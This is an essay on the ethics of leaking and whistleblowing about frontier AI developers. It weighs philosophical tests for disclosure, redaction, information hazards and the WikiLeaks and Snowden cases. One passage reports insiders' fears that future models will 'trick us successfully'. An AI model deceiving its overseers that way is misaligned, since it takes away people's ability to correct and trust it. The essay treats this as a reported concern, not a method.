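# The ethics of leaking and whistleblowing about AI developers: public interest, harm to individuals and redaction

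## What whistleblowing and leaking are, and whom they can harm

Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone, inside or outside the organisation, who may be able to act on it. A leak is any unauthorised release of confidential information, whatever its motive and whether or not it shows wrongdoing. Both happen in hospitals, banks, armies and ministries, and in the past few years they have become a regular source of news about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). People who work there sometimes learn things that the public does not know but might have good reason to. They must decide whether to speak, to whom, and how much to disclose, and either speaking or staying silent can harm other people.

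### Where the two overlap

In March 2024 Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection regulator, about the company's image generator, Copilot Designer. Jones warned that harmless requests sometimes produced harmful pictures, such as one of a sexually objectified woman in response to the words "car accident" alone. O'Brien reported in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (2024) that Jones claims to be a whistleblower, and the claim seems right. It is harder to call the test results a leak, since the broadcaster CNBC successfully repeated the tests, according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

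The reverse case is Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets, meaning confidential business information that the law protects because its secrecy has value. Ding stole thousands of pages on Google's AI technology, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that Ding wanted the material for a startup in China. Ding took confidential papers without permission but was not trying to warn anyone.

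Most arguments are about cases in between. James Comey, the former FBI director, asked a friend to give a reporter a memo about conversations with President Trump, who called Comey a leaker. Dana Gold of the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers, rejected the label, arguing that it discredits both the source and the information, as Veeneman recounts in *Leaking vs. Whistleblowing*. That is a fair point about rhetoric, but someone can be both a leaker and a whistleblower. Gold's own organisation counts leaking evidence of wrongdoing to the media as one way to blow the whistle, according to Santa Clara University's *Whistle Blowing in the Public Sector*. Shadle's *The Ethics of Leaking* treats all whistleblowing as a kind of leaking, which cannot be quite right either, because an engineer who tells the board about a failed safety test has blown the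 whistle without leaking anything.

Scholars also disagree about whether an internal report counts as whistleblowing. Peter Jubb, whose analysis Delmas summarises in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (2015), counts a report as whistleblowing only if it goes to someone outside the organisation and the information enters the public domain. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2014)7* (2014) includes reports made inside an organisation and reserves "disclosure" for making information public. The wider usage fits AI companies better because it covers an employee who raises a concern inside the company and then gives up. Under the Council's principles, a whistleblower who turns out to be mistaken should keep legal protection, provided they had reasonable grounds for believing the information.

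### Why outsiders depend on insiders

A frontier model can do a great deal before anyone outside the company has access to it, whereas a faulty car ends up on the road, where an inspector can take it apart. Developers already use their systems internally, sometimes for a long time before release, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on this practice, known as internal deployment. Companies may even have strong commercial reasons to keep their best future systems in-house permanently and use them for research into the next ones.

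*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem for regulators. Whether a law covers an AI system depends on facts such as the computing power used to train it, its capabilities or its use. A regulator needs those facts to establish jurisdiction, but has no authority to demand them until it has jurisdiction. Information about systems that a company uses only internally comes out when the company chooses to release it or an employee discloses it.

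A second difficulty is that much of what worries insiders breaks no law. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier developers wrote in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks they feared were "not yet regulated". *Anonymous Sources*, a case collection by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group that supports insiders, describes a case from April 2025 in which eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the *Financial Times* that the company had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days. A developer can do this without breaking the law, but people who use the models would still want to know about it.

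In November 2026 more than two dozen sources described a widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it, as Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026). One researcher predicted that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", a quote reprinted in Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to* (2026). People without access to those models could not have raised the alarm first or checked it afterwards, so the public depends on insiders for such warnings and has to take much of what they say on trust.

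Whistleblowing is also a patchy way of learning about an industry. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that an insider has to recognise a problem, understand why it would matter to a regulator and accept the risk to their career. Even then, outsiders do not learn what normal operations look like, so it is hard to tell whether a leaked incident is rare or routine.

### What insiders hold

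Some of a frontier developer's internal material is evidence of wrongdoing, some is only confidential, and a single file can contain both kinds. The table sorts the main types of material. Model weights are the numbers, produced by training, that make up the working model.

| Material | What it can show | What is merely secret, or dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Safety test results | The company knew of a hazard and denied it, or released the model anyway | Scores of unreleased models; the exact prompts that draw out dangerous answers |
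| Incident reports | The company hid an accident or a misuse from users or authorities | Users' personal details; weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet |
| Internal messages | Who knew what, and when | Half-formed opinions, jokes, private matters |
| Contracts | Terms that silence staff; uses the company publicly disowns | Prices and partners' commercial terms |
| Model weights | Very little by themselves | The model itself, which a holder can run without the developer's safeguards |
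| Security details | The company misled others about its protections | A guide for the next thief |

The interesting disputes arise in the top four rows. The case against publishing weights is almost clear, since it is hard to think of a wrong that only publishing them would expose. The same is true of security details, because an employee can tell a regulator that security is weak without telling the public how to breach it.

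Two stories in AIWI's collection show this mixture. In 2025 insiders said that Stargate, OpenAI's joint project to build $500 billion of AI infrastructure, had stalled, with no data-centre deals completed six months after it was announced at the White House. Investors and officials would like to know that, but slow progress is not misconduct. The same year anonymous Meta engineers told reporters that Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, was not ready, and that Meta had submitted a specially optimised version of Llama 4, not the one it gave the public, to benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. The delay is an ordinary business secret, but the benchmark submission affects whether anyone could trust the scores, and a source could have disclosed it without revealing the delay.

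### Who can receive a disclosure

The possible recipients, roughly from nearest the source to farthest, are a manager, the board, a regulator, a legislator, a third-party evaluator (an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or investigates its incidents), a journalist and the whole public. Jones tried nearly all of them, but went to the public before the regulator and reached the board only near the end. Jones first went to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI and to executives responsible for the image generator. Microsoft suggested taking the findings to OpenAI, whose model the product used, and Jones did so. In December 2023 Jones posted an open letter to OpenAI on LinkedIn, then took it down when Microsoft's lawyers demanded it. Jones then met Senate staff, approached the attorney general of Washington state, and later wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's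 board.

Managers can fix a problem fastest, but they also have the most obvious reason not to. Formal company channels do not always help. Transformer reported in *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that OpenAI's ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. A board has authority over managers but often learns only what they tell it. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) proposes a unit, separate from management, that would take reports from whistleblowers and pass them to the board. This is attractive for AI because very sensitive information could reach someone with power without spreading far.

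Regulators can investigate, and legislators can hold hearings and change the law. Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, told a Senate committee that the company could not by itself make responsible decisions about AI of human-level generality, and asked for independent oversight. Third-party evaluators rarely have legal powers and may need the developer's goodwill to access its models, but they can tell whether a technical claim makes sense. METR, one such evaluator, corroborated the account of OpenAI's shortened tests, according to AIWI.

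Journalists reach the most people and, unlike employees, have made no promises to the company. Boot notes in *Leaks and the Limits of Press Freedom* (2019) that a whistleblower can seldom inform the public without them, and that the public interest can be a reason to withhold a story as well as to publish it. AIWI found that the press was the main route in most of the sixteen AI-safety disclosures it examined from March 2025 to February 2026. This partly reflects which cases are easy to find, because a concern that a manager quietly resolves produces no news story.

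The further outside the company a source takes material, the more independence from the company they gain and the less control they have over the material. Once a file is on the internet, for example, nobody can recall it. The Council of Europe says governments should generally encourage reports inside the organisation and to regulators, but that the right channel depends on the circumstances of each case.

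### Who can suffer

The source is usually the first person harmed. The Council of Europe's list of forms of retaliation, meaning punishment for making a disclosure, includes dismissal, demotion, lost promotions, punitive transfers and harassment. Anonymity reduces the risk but does not remove it. AIWI records that in February 2026 a person familiar with the matter said OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents, and had used it to work out which employees could have seen leaked information. That autumn the company dismissed three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material, as Riley reported in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (2026).

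Named employees are the people the material identifies, other than its source. Their responsibility for what it reveals varies widely. In 2025 an anonymous Meta employee disclosed a 200-page internal document that allowed chatbots to engage children "romantically or sensually", and Meta confirmed that it was real. According to AIWI, legal and engineering staff and the company's chief ethicist had approved it. Someone who approved such a rule bears some responsibility for it. An engineer who merely appears in the comments or on the list of recipients may have objected in a meeting that left no record, so readers of the document would not know.

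Disclosures can also be wrong and harm innocent people. In 2012 a new employee at a Canadian health ministry wrongly concluded that nearly every research contract she saw involved malfeasance. The ministry abruptly fired seven people, and one researcher died by suicide. The government eventually paid the victims millions of dollars. The Council of Europe's principles preserve ordinary legal remedies for anyone harmed by an inaccurate disclosure, but such remedies come years after the harm.

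Third parties are people outside the organisation whose information appears in the material, such as users, patients or informants. AI companies hold an unusual amount of this information because people tell chatbots about their private lives. In 2025, more than thirty current and former xAI workers told *Business Insider* that users had asked the company's chatbot, Grok, for sexual images of children. That was plainly worth reporting, and the workers could describe the pattern without handing over the conversations, which might identify a victim. Disclosures from government can do even greater harm. Delmas accepts that naming covert agents puts their lives at risk, but concludes that sources should edit the material carefully rather than never disclose it.

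Disclosures can also harm colleagues, though less visibly. Employees owe loyalty to one another as well as to the organisation, and a disclosure can betray coworkers who would not have approved of it, an objection that Kumar and Santoro discuss in *A Justification of Whistleblowing*. Safety researchers who expect their messages to appear in a newspaper may also stop writing down their doubts, so the next insider with a concern would have less evidence for it. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. Loss of trust in a company is different when a true disclosure shows that the company had not earned it. Delmas makes this argument about governments, and sees no reason to regret the loss of trust that an institution did not deserve.

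Last, a disclosure meant to protect the public can harm it. An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading true information, and some of the information in a frontier developer's files clearly poses one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) favours protecting AI whistleblowers, but lists the misuse of information to compromise safety and security among the concerns to weigh against that protection. Suppose a test found that a model gave workable instructions for a weapon, and the company released the model anyway. The public has a strong claim to know about the release but no claim to see the instructions, and a single page of the test report may contain both.

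## Ethical tests for disclosing a secret

An employee who holds such a report has to work out whether they may disclose any of it and whether they must. These questions are separate because whistleblowers often lose their careers, and a person can be free to make that sacrifice without anyone having the right to demand it. Most of the philosophy on whistleblowing grew out of cases about unsafe products and, later, state secrets, and parts of it don't fit AI companies well.

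### De George and the prevention of harm

Richard De George, an American business ethicist, set out the best-known test in a discussion of the Ford Pinto, a car of the 1970s whose fuel tank was prone to rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces the wording. Engineers and other employees may go public about the safety of a product if:

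1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. they have told their superiors about their concerns; and
3. having got no satisfaction there, they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

They have an obligation to go public only if two further conditions hold:

4. they have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and the company's policy is wrong; and
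5. there is strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

De George assumes that employees owe their company some loyalty, so they need a justification for going public. Preventing a great enough harm to society is one. Obliging them to go public requires a stronger case because whistleblowers suffer for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* gives the example of Tyler Shultz, who reported the blood-testing company Theranos to a state regulator in 2015. The company's lawyers hounded Shultz and his family, which cost them hundreds of thousands of dollars. Few people would say that anyone is obliged to accept such treatment for a disclosure that will probably achieve nothing.

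Read literally, the first condition is too strict. It requires that the product *will* do harm, so an engineer who is reasonably mistaken never had permission to speak. The Council of Europe's principles are more lenient and keep legal protection for mistaken whistleblowers who had reasonable grounds. It makes more sense to require good grounds for permission to speak and save De George's tougher standard of proof for the obligation to speak. The third condition also takes time to meet, and an employee who learns on Thursday that a model will launch on Monday can't work their way up to the board before then.

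Ronald Duska argues that employees owe their company no loyalty, because they merely exchange labour for money and a company is not the sort of thing to which anyone can owe loyalty. Even if that is right, people at AI companies have usually promised confidentiality, and a promise can bind without loyalty. Delmas, discussing government employees, argues that the moral weight of a promise depends partly on what is promised. A gangster in *The Sopranos* who promises to keep quiet about a murder has no duty to do so. A promise to keep a developer's secrets has real weight when the secret is a product plan, but much less when it is a danger to the public.

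### Bok and the accused

De George's conditions leave out the people whom a disclosure accuses. In *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities*, the philosopher Sissela Bok (1980) describes whistleblowers as people who sound an alarm from within their own organisation about neglect or abuses that threaten the public interest. She identifies three elements of whistleblowing, each of which carries a duty. It is dissent, so whistleblowers must get the facts right and be sure that the public interest is at stake. It is a breach of loyalty to their organisation, so they should look for a less drastic route first. It is also an accusation, so they owe fairness to the people they accuse.

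Bok adds that the threat has to be present or close. A defect in a railway that is about to carry passengers justifies an alarm, but a defect in a closed line or a possible problem in one that engineers are still designing does not. This is a difficulty for AI insiders, many of whom are most afraid of systems that do not exist yet. The thirteen signatories of the 2024 open letter were mostly warning about where the technology was heading. Bok's restriction seems right for accusations, since it is unfair to blame particular people for a disaster that may never happen. It seems too strict for warnings that accuse nobody, because once a danger from a very capable model is close, it may be too late to do much about it.

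### Davis and complicity

In 1996 the American philosopher Michael Davis argued that the harm-based view does not fit what whistleblowers do, and he presented the mismatch as three paradoxes.

Defenders of the harm-based view compare the whistleblower's duty to that of a passer-by who can save a stranger with little sacrifice. The paradox of burden is that whistleblowing rarely requires so little, so it is unclear why the same reasoning should oblige anyone to do it.

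The paradox of missing harm arises because some famous whistleblowers had no harm left to prevent. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the booster rockets for the space shuttle *Challenger*, had argued against its final launch. His best-known disclosure was his testimony to the presidential commission that investigated the disaster, after the seven astronauts had died.

The last paradox is that of failure. Whistleblowers seldom stop the harm, and almost none could have had strong evidence beforehand that they would. De George's final condition requires such evidence, so it excuses nearly everyone, including people who most of us think did their duty.

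Davis's alternative is based on the employee's own part in the wrong. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, an employee must blow the whistle when they believe that their firm is engaged in seriously wrongful behaviour and that their work will contribute to it unless they publicly reveal what they know. Davis also requires that these beliefs be justified and true. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* describes this as a justification that focuses on the distribution of guilt. It helps to justify the sacrifice that whistleblowing can require, because people generally accept that you may have to give up much more to avoid taking part in a fraud than to stop somebody else's. It also applies when whistleblowing fails to stop the wrong, since the whistleblower no longer contributes to it.

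A defender of De George can answer the *Challenger* example by pointing out that Boisjoly's evidence might protect the next crew. The other two paradoxes are harder to dismiss. But Davis's complicity theory has problems too. Under it, only current insiders can be whistleblowers, which excludes Edward Snowden and Jeffrey Wigand, who exposed the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. It would also exclude many of the former employees who have spoken about AI companies. And someone worried only about their own complicity could resign silently, which might end their complicity but would not inform anyone else.

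George Brenkert, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets beside Davis's, bases the duty to blow the whistle on preventing wrongdoing, so it also covers people who took no part in the wrongdoing. *Obligatory whistleblowing* (Boot 2019) defends a complicity-based obligation for civil servants to disclose government wrongdoing.

### Whistleblowing as part of the job

The accounts so far picture a lone employee facing a hard choice. Ceva and Bocchiola (2019), in *Theories of whistleblowing*, call this family of views "extrema ratio" (last resort) and contrast it with a "deontic" family, which treats reporting wrongdoing as an ordinary duty of an organisation's members. On the deontic view, members answer to one another for how they use their positions, and reporting is how the organisation finds and corrects its own faults. In *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?*, Ceva and Bocchiola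 conclude that whistleblowing is a duty when it is part of an institution's normal practice of accountability, but that as an individual act of dissent it can be praiseworthy without being a duty.

This moves much of the burden from the employee to the employer. If reporting is part of the job, the company must provide a channel for it and must not punish people for using it. The idea is attractive for a frontier developer, where few outsiders could follow the technical argument, but it helps less when the channel is a bad one. Ceva and Bocchiola also write mainly about public institutions, whose staff hold their powers on the public's behalf, which is only loosely true of a private company's employees.

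Santoro (2023), in *Whistleblowing and Complicity in Normative Theorizing on Political Corruption*, disputes a related account by Ceva and Maria Paola Ferretti. Santoro wants disclosure to remain a last resort, and objects that people in a hierarchy differ in their power to resist an unjust practice, and therefore in their responsibility for it. Santoro and Kumar had earlier proposed a different kind of test, under which a disclosure should be informative, truthful and backed by evidence, and the person who makes it should have the right intent. Many leaks would fail even this modest test, such as a dump of files that the leaker has not read.

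### State secrets: Delmas against Sagar

Disclosing a government's secrets raises an objection that has no close equivalent when the secrets belong to a car company. In a democracy, voters choose the people who decide what the government keeps secret, and someone who publishes classified material overrules those people. Delmas calls this "political vigilantism", meaning that it crosses the boundaries around state secrets to challenge how the state allocates or uses its power. Delmas thinks it is normally wrong, but that other considerations can outweigh the wrong if three conditions are met. The state must be hiding serious wrongdoing, or a policy the public ought to know about and debate. The whistleblower should generally have tried lawful routes first, unless there is reason to think them useless. The whistleblower must also take serious precautions to limit the harm, by choosing recipients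 carefully and removing the names of innocent people whom publication would endanger.

A secret can meet the first of these conditions without involving anything illegal. Delmas gives the example of the American government's count of the dead in Iraq and Afghanistan. There was nothing wrong with keeping a count, but the White House had denied having one. A disclosure that fails one of the conditions may still be justified. Delmas thinks that Chelsea Manning's failure to edit the diplomatic cables she gave to WikiLeaks stained the justification for releasing them without necessarily destroying it.

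In *Secrets and Leaks*, Sagar has a similar worry about secrecy but is much less comfortable with leakers. Lawmakers and judges are supposed to check the executive, but they lack the information to judge its claims, so they often defer to it, and abuses tend to come out through the press instead. A private individual whom nobody elected then makes decisions about national security. That person may have only some of the relevant information, and the public can't easily correct them. A review of the book, published by the CIA, makes the same point about Snowden's leaks, that people without inside knowledge could hardly tell whether the programmes served national security or concealed wrongdoing.

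Under Sagar's test, which is stricter than Delmas's, a disclosure should reveal an abuse of public authority on clear and convincing evidence, pose no disproportionate threat to public safety, release no more than necessary, and come from someone willing to give their name so that others can examine their motives. Delmas defends anonymity because the likely consequences of speaking openly include prison and the loss of a career. A name helps the public judge a source, but requiring one will silence many honest people. Sagar thinks society should treat anonymous leaks with suspicion but has to tolerate them because it has no better check.

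Delmas replies to the objection about judgement that we already allow citizens to assess the merits of a law, although the law claims to settle the matter for them. This is a good answer on whether whistleblowers may judge for themselves, but Delmas is too optimistic about whether they will judge correctly. The essay puts the risk of deluded whistleblowing at "next to null" if the whistleblower has tried lawful routes and limited the harm, but neither precaution corrects a misreading of the documents. The employee at the Canadian health ministry who saw malfeasance in ordinary research contracts could have removed every name and still been wrong about what the contracts meant.

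Bellaby (2017) argues in *The ethics of whistleblowing* that telling more overseers the secret would not solve the problem, because it would only create another layer of people whom nobody observes.

Only half of Sagar's worry applies to an AI company. An employee who defies a frontier developer's board does not defy the voters, because no electorate chose that board. But an employee on one team can easily misunderstand what another team has done, just as an official can.

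### What the source owes to a named employee

Most of these tests weigh the public's interest against the organisation's. Named employees have at least three claims that are separate from both.

Privacy is the most familiar reason for keeping a secret. People write work messages expecting only a few colleagues to read them. Their claim to privacy is strongest when the detail has nothing to do with the wrong. Delmas says, for example, that officials' extramarital affairs do not deserve the exposure that war crimes do. The claim is weaker when the message is evidence of the wrong, since an executive's order to mislead a regulator is not a private matter.

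Another test is fairness to the accused, who should be able to hear a charge and answer it before others decide. A leaked email usually reaches readers before the people in it can reply. A named employee at an AI company may find it especially hard to reply, because they have probably signed the same confidentiality agreement as the source and might have to leak something themselves to explain what they meant.

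The third claim is to protection from disproportionate punishment. A court sets a penalty that fits the offence and eventually ends, but public anger has neither limit. It tends to fall on whoever is easiest to find or quote, and it will still appear in search results years later when the person applies for a job. Nor is it adjusted for the differences in power that Santoro points to, so an assistant may suffer as much as the manager who gave the order.

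On a simple consequentialist view, which judges acts only by their results, good enough consequences can override all these considerations. If naming one innocent employee makes a million people slightly safer, the total benefit may outweigh the harm to that employee. But this reasoning would justify naming people very often, because the public is always large and the named employee is only one person. The source who weighs the benefits against the harm also has a stake in the answer. Many philosophers hold instead that people have rights which limit what others may do to them for the general good, although most of them would let a big enough disaster override those rights.

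In practice the two views conflict less often than this suggests, because a name seldom adds much to the benefit. Readers learn nearly as much from "a project manager" as from the manager's name. Identity matters when it is part of the evidence, for instance if the chief executive told legislators that a test had taken place and an email proves that the executive knew otherwise. In such cases the person also has the weakest claim to protection. The hard cases involve innocent people whom a job title alone would identify. Identifying them would be justified only if the benefit were large and could not be obtained another way. Often it can be, since a regulator can use a name without publishing it.

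### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in a 2011 paper that sorts such hazards into types, three of which are useful here. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details, because knowing that something is possible can lead people to work on it. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already public that people who might misuse it had overlooked.

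When a model gives out instructions for a weapon, the instructions and the prompt that produces them are data hazards, and a source can omit both. The fact that the model can do this is an idea hazard, which the source can't edit out because it is what the public needs to know. The source can still reduce the danger by telling the developer or a regulator first and giving them time to fix the weakness before the story comes out.

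Companies and governments have an interest in exaggerating the hazards of disclosure. American officials said that publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, would endanger troops and national safety, but Delmas notes that no evidence ever supported this claim. Such claims should therefore be checked by someone who does not benefit from the secrecy. Secrecy also has risks, because hospitals and police cannot prepare for a danger they have not heard of.

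### A skipped test

Imagine a frontier developer has publicly promised to test every new model, before release, for its ability to help people make biological weapons. Suppose also that no law requires the test or makes the promise binding. A competitor is about to launch, so an executive decides to release the next model without the test. An employee sees the email thread in which a project manager, on the executive's orders, takes the test off the schedule. The employee complains to their own manager, who says that the model after this one will be fully tested.

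| Test | May the employee go public? | What difference does it make that nobody knows the danger? |
|---|---|---|
| De George | Only if the model threatens serious harm, and only after trying the board; almost certainly no obligation | A great deal, since harm is the main condition |
| Bok | Yes, if the facts are right and gentler routes have failed, with any accusation aimed at the executive | Some, since neglect can threaten the public before anyone has proved harm |
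| Davis | They must, if their own work helps to mislead the public | Some, since a broken promise is a graver wrong when the danger is real |
| Ceva and Bocchiola | They have a duty to use the company's own channels, but no duty to dissent alone | Little, since the company should answer for the decision anyway |
| Kumar and Santoro | Yes, if they mean to serve the public and stick to what the emails prove | Little, unless they claim to know that the model is dangerous |
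| Delmas, by analogy | Yes, once lawful routes have failed or look useless | Little, since the public ought to know about the decision itself |
| Sagar, by analogy | Probably not, since the launch is lawful and the employee may not know the whole story | A great deal, since the evidence has to be clear |

Nobody in the table offers a good reason to publish the whole thread, including the project manager's name and the test questions. Most would also have the employee try the board or another internal channel before going outside the company. They disagree about what happens if the board does nothing, mainly over whether the employee has to show harm or only a wrong.

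Showing harm is very hard here. Suppose the employee guesses that there is one chance in a thousand that the model will help someone kill ten thousand people. The expected toll, the probability multiplied by the number of deaths, is ten deaths, and most people would call such a product seriously dangerous. If the true chance is one in a million, the expected toll is a hundredth of a death, and the launch looks no worse than many ordinary products. The employee has no good way to choose between these figures, so a test meant to help people decide whether to disclose gives little help.

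This exposes a weakness in the harm-based view. If employees may speak only when they have good evidence of danger, a company can keep them quiet by doing little or no testing. A sensible version of De George's first condition would therefore count removing a safeguard against a very serious harm as a harm in itself, or at least as a good enough reason to speak.

Davis's theory avoids that problem but gives odd results elsewhere. An employee who writes the announcement that the model has passed all the promised tests is plainly helping to deceive people and has to do something about it. A colleague in payroll who saw the same emails contributes almost nothing to the deception and, on Davis's account, has no duty. Most people would think the colleague has at least some reason to speak.

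The employee's position is much stronger if they claim only that the company promised a test and released the model without it. The emails may prove this, whereas the employee cannot support the claim that the model is dangerous. The narrower claim also gives the public most of what it needs to demand that the company run the test now. Sagar's worry about knowledge still applies, because an outside laboratory might have run an equivalent test that doesn't appear in the email thread. The employee should ask about that inside the company before telling anyone outside.

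Now suppose the company quietly runs the test a month after the launch, the model gives workable help with a weapon, and the company leaves it on sale. This evidence meets De George's condition on harm, and the employee may have an obligation to go public if publicity would probably force the company to withdraw the model. The other theorists' reasons for disclosure also grow stronger. But the test report is now much more dangerous to publish, because readers would learn from it that the model can help with a weapon. The employee would do best to take the full report to a regulator who can act on it quickly and, if the regulator does not act, to tell the public only that the model failed the test and is still on sale.

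## WikiLeaks and Snowden: two ways of publishing government secrets

Two large disclosures of American state secrets show how hard it is to publish what the public needs and hold back the rest. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave hundreds of thousands of documents to WikiLeaks, a website founded by Julian Assange that publishes leaked material. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and breaks codes for the US government, gave a large archive to a few journalists and left most decisions about publication to them. WikiLeaks at first released American diplomatic cables in much the same way as Snowden's journalists later worked, but the two cases ended roughly as people often describe them, the first as a dump and the second as careful journalism.

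### What came out, and what the publishers removed

Manning tried the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* first, got nowhere, and turned to WikiLeaks in early 2010.

| Release | Documents | What the publishers held back |
|---|---|---|
| Afghan war logs, July 2010 | About 91,000, of which WikiLeaks published some 75,000 | About 15,000 whole reports; many informants' names stayed in the rest |
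| Iraq war logs, October 2010 | 391,832 | Names, which software stripped out |
| Diplomatic cables, from November 2010 | 251,287, of which 2,017 were public by 11 January 2011 | Most of the cables, and the names of vulnerable people in those published |
| The same cables, September 2011 | All 251,287 | Nothing |
| Snowden's files, from June 2013 | Total unknown; journalists published a small fraction | Most of the archive, and most junior employees' names |

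WikiLeaks said it held back part of the Afghan logs because its source had asked it to minimise harm. But withholding some reports could not protect informants named in the ones it published. The organisation did better with the Iraq logs three months later. Its software removed any word not in an English dictionary, which took out most names along with a good deal of harmless text.

WikiLeaks worked with five newspapers and magazines, including the *Guardian* and *Der Spiegel*, to publish the diplomatic cables. Their journalists chose which cables to publish and removed the names of people at risk, and WikiLeaks posted the edited versions. Two days before publication, Assange invited the State Department to say which names would put people in danger. Its legal adviser, Harold Koh, refused to negotiate over stolen documents. The refusal is understandable, but it left the editing to people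 who knew less than the government about who was in danger.

Then the arrangement failed. WikiLeaks volunteers had put an encrypted file containing all the cables online as insurance. In February 2011 the *Guardian* journalist David Leigh published the passphrase in a book, believing it was temporary. In August the German weekly *Der Freitag* reported enough of this for others to find and decrypt the file. Soon anyone could read the cables, and the previous nine months of careful editing no longer protected anyone. WikiLeaks then published all of them itself, unedited. Its defenders say, correctly, that the cables were already public, but WikiLeaks made the names much easier to find.

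### Snowden and the journalists

Snowden approached Glenn Greenwald, Laura Poitras and Barton Gellman and asked them to judge what the public needed to know, but he did not always leave that judgement to them. Gellman, who was writing for the *Washington Post*, recalled that Snowden wanted a guarantee that the paper would publish all 41 slides of a presentation about one surveillance programme within 72 hours. Gellman refused. The paper asked officials what harm the slides might do, and printed four of the 41.

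Few people know how much material Snowden took. WGBH (2013) cited a *New York Times* report that American investigators might never find out. A House committee later put the total at about 1.5 million documents, which Snowden and his supporters dispute. The *Guardian*'s editor told a British parliamentary committee in December 2013 that the paper had published about 1 per cent of the files it received.

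The journalists made mistakes even with this small share. The Associated Press' *Media sometimes try, fail to keep NSA's secrets* (2014) counted at least eight accidental disclosures, which exposed the names of at least six intelligence workers. In the best-known case, the *New York Times* covered an employee's name in an NSA presentation it published, but the name was still in the electronic file. Within minutes the name was circulating online, and someone set up a parody Twitter account. The same document indicated which smartphone a terrorist group had once preferred, a possible clue to how the NSA had monitored the group. Canadian and Brazilian broadcasters exposed five more names by showing documents on screen.

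Consulting officials did not always prevent these errors. The *Guardian* published a document that appeared to identify a surveillance target living abroad. The paper said it had checked the document with American officials, who had not advised against publishing it. A software engineer then tried to contact the man at his office to warn him.

Vice argued that the journalists, not Snowden, were to blame for such errors. The errors were theirs, but a source who gives an archive to several newsrooms can expect somebody to make a mistake, and every extra page increases the risk. The source therefore shares some responsibility for the number of names in the archive, even when someone else has promised to remove them.

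### Harm to the people named

The best evidence on deaths comes from Robert Carr, a retired brigadier general who led the Pentagon's task force on the WikiLeaks disclosures and testified for the prosecution at Manning's sentencing in 2013. Nextgov's *The Government Can't Connect a Single Death to Bradley Manning's Leaks* (2013) reports that Carr first told the court the Afghan logs had led to one killing. The Taliban had claimed to have found an informant in the logs and executed him. But Courthouse News reported that the man's name was not in the leaked material, and the judge barred the testimony as hearsay. HuffPost's *Bradley Manning Trial Witness Says Zero Deaths Linked To Names* reports that Carr also knew of no source in Iraq who had died because the logs named them. (Both titles use Manning's former first name.) In 2010 Admiral Mike Mullen, the most senior US military officer, had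 said that Assange might already have blood on his hands.

The government's written reviews were also milder than its public statements. According to court filings described in Alexa O'Brien's *Damage Assessments*, Manning's lawyers said the task force had found the leaked information to be old, low-level or already known, though their summary may have been selective. In 2017 the government released a heavily redacted copy of the task force's final report. In it, the task force expected the Afghan logs to have no significant strategic effect but thought they could seriously harm informants and the Afghan population.

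The risk could have been serious even though no death has been proven. Carr said that the documents identified about 900 Afghans in some way (Our Weekly, 2013), and a Taliban spokesman had announced in 2010 that the group would search the logs for spies. Nobody should impose a one-in-a-thousand risk of death on a stranger without a very good reason, but if each of the 900 had separately run that risk, the chance that all of them would survive would still have been about 41 per cent (0.999^900).

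The Pentagon might also have missed a death. According to Courthouse News, another prosecution witness, Donegan, testified that it was hard to find and warn people in the logs who lived in the Afghan countryside, and that living in Afghanistan was itself dangerous. The defence pointed out that many Afghans share the same names, which can be spelled in many ways. Donegan replied that an enemy could still identify people from the places, dates and times in the reports.

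There is better evidence that some people suffered harms other than death or injury. In the proceedings to extradite Assange from Britain, American prosecutors said that the disclosures had put well over a hundred people at risk and that about fifty had sought and received help. They said that some had fled their countries with their families, and that others had lost their jobs or had their assets frozen. They also said that some sources had disappeared, but admitted that they could not prove WikiLeaks was the reason. The extradition court did not have to decide whether the prosecutors' claims were true.

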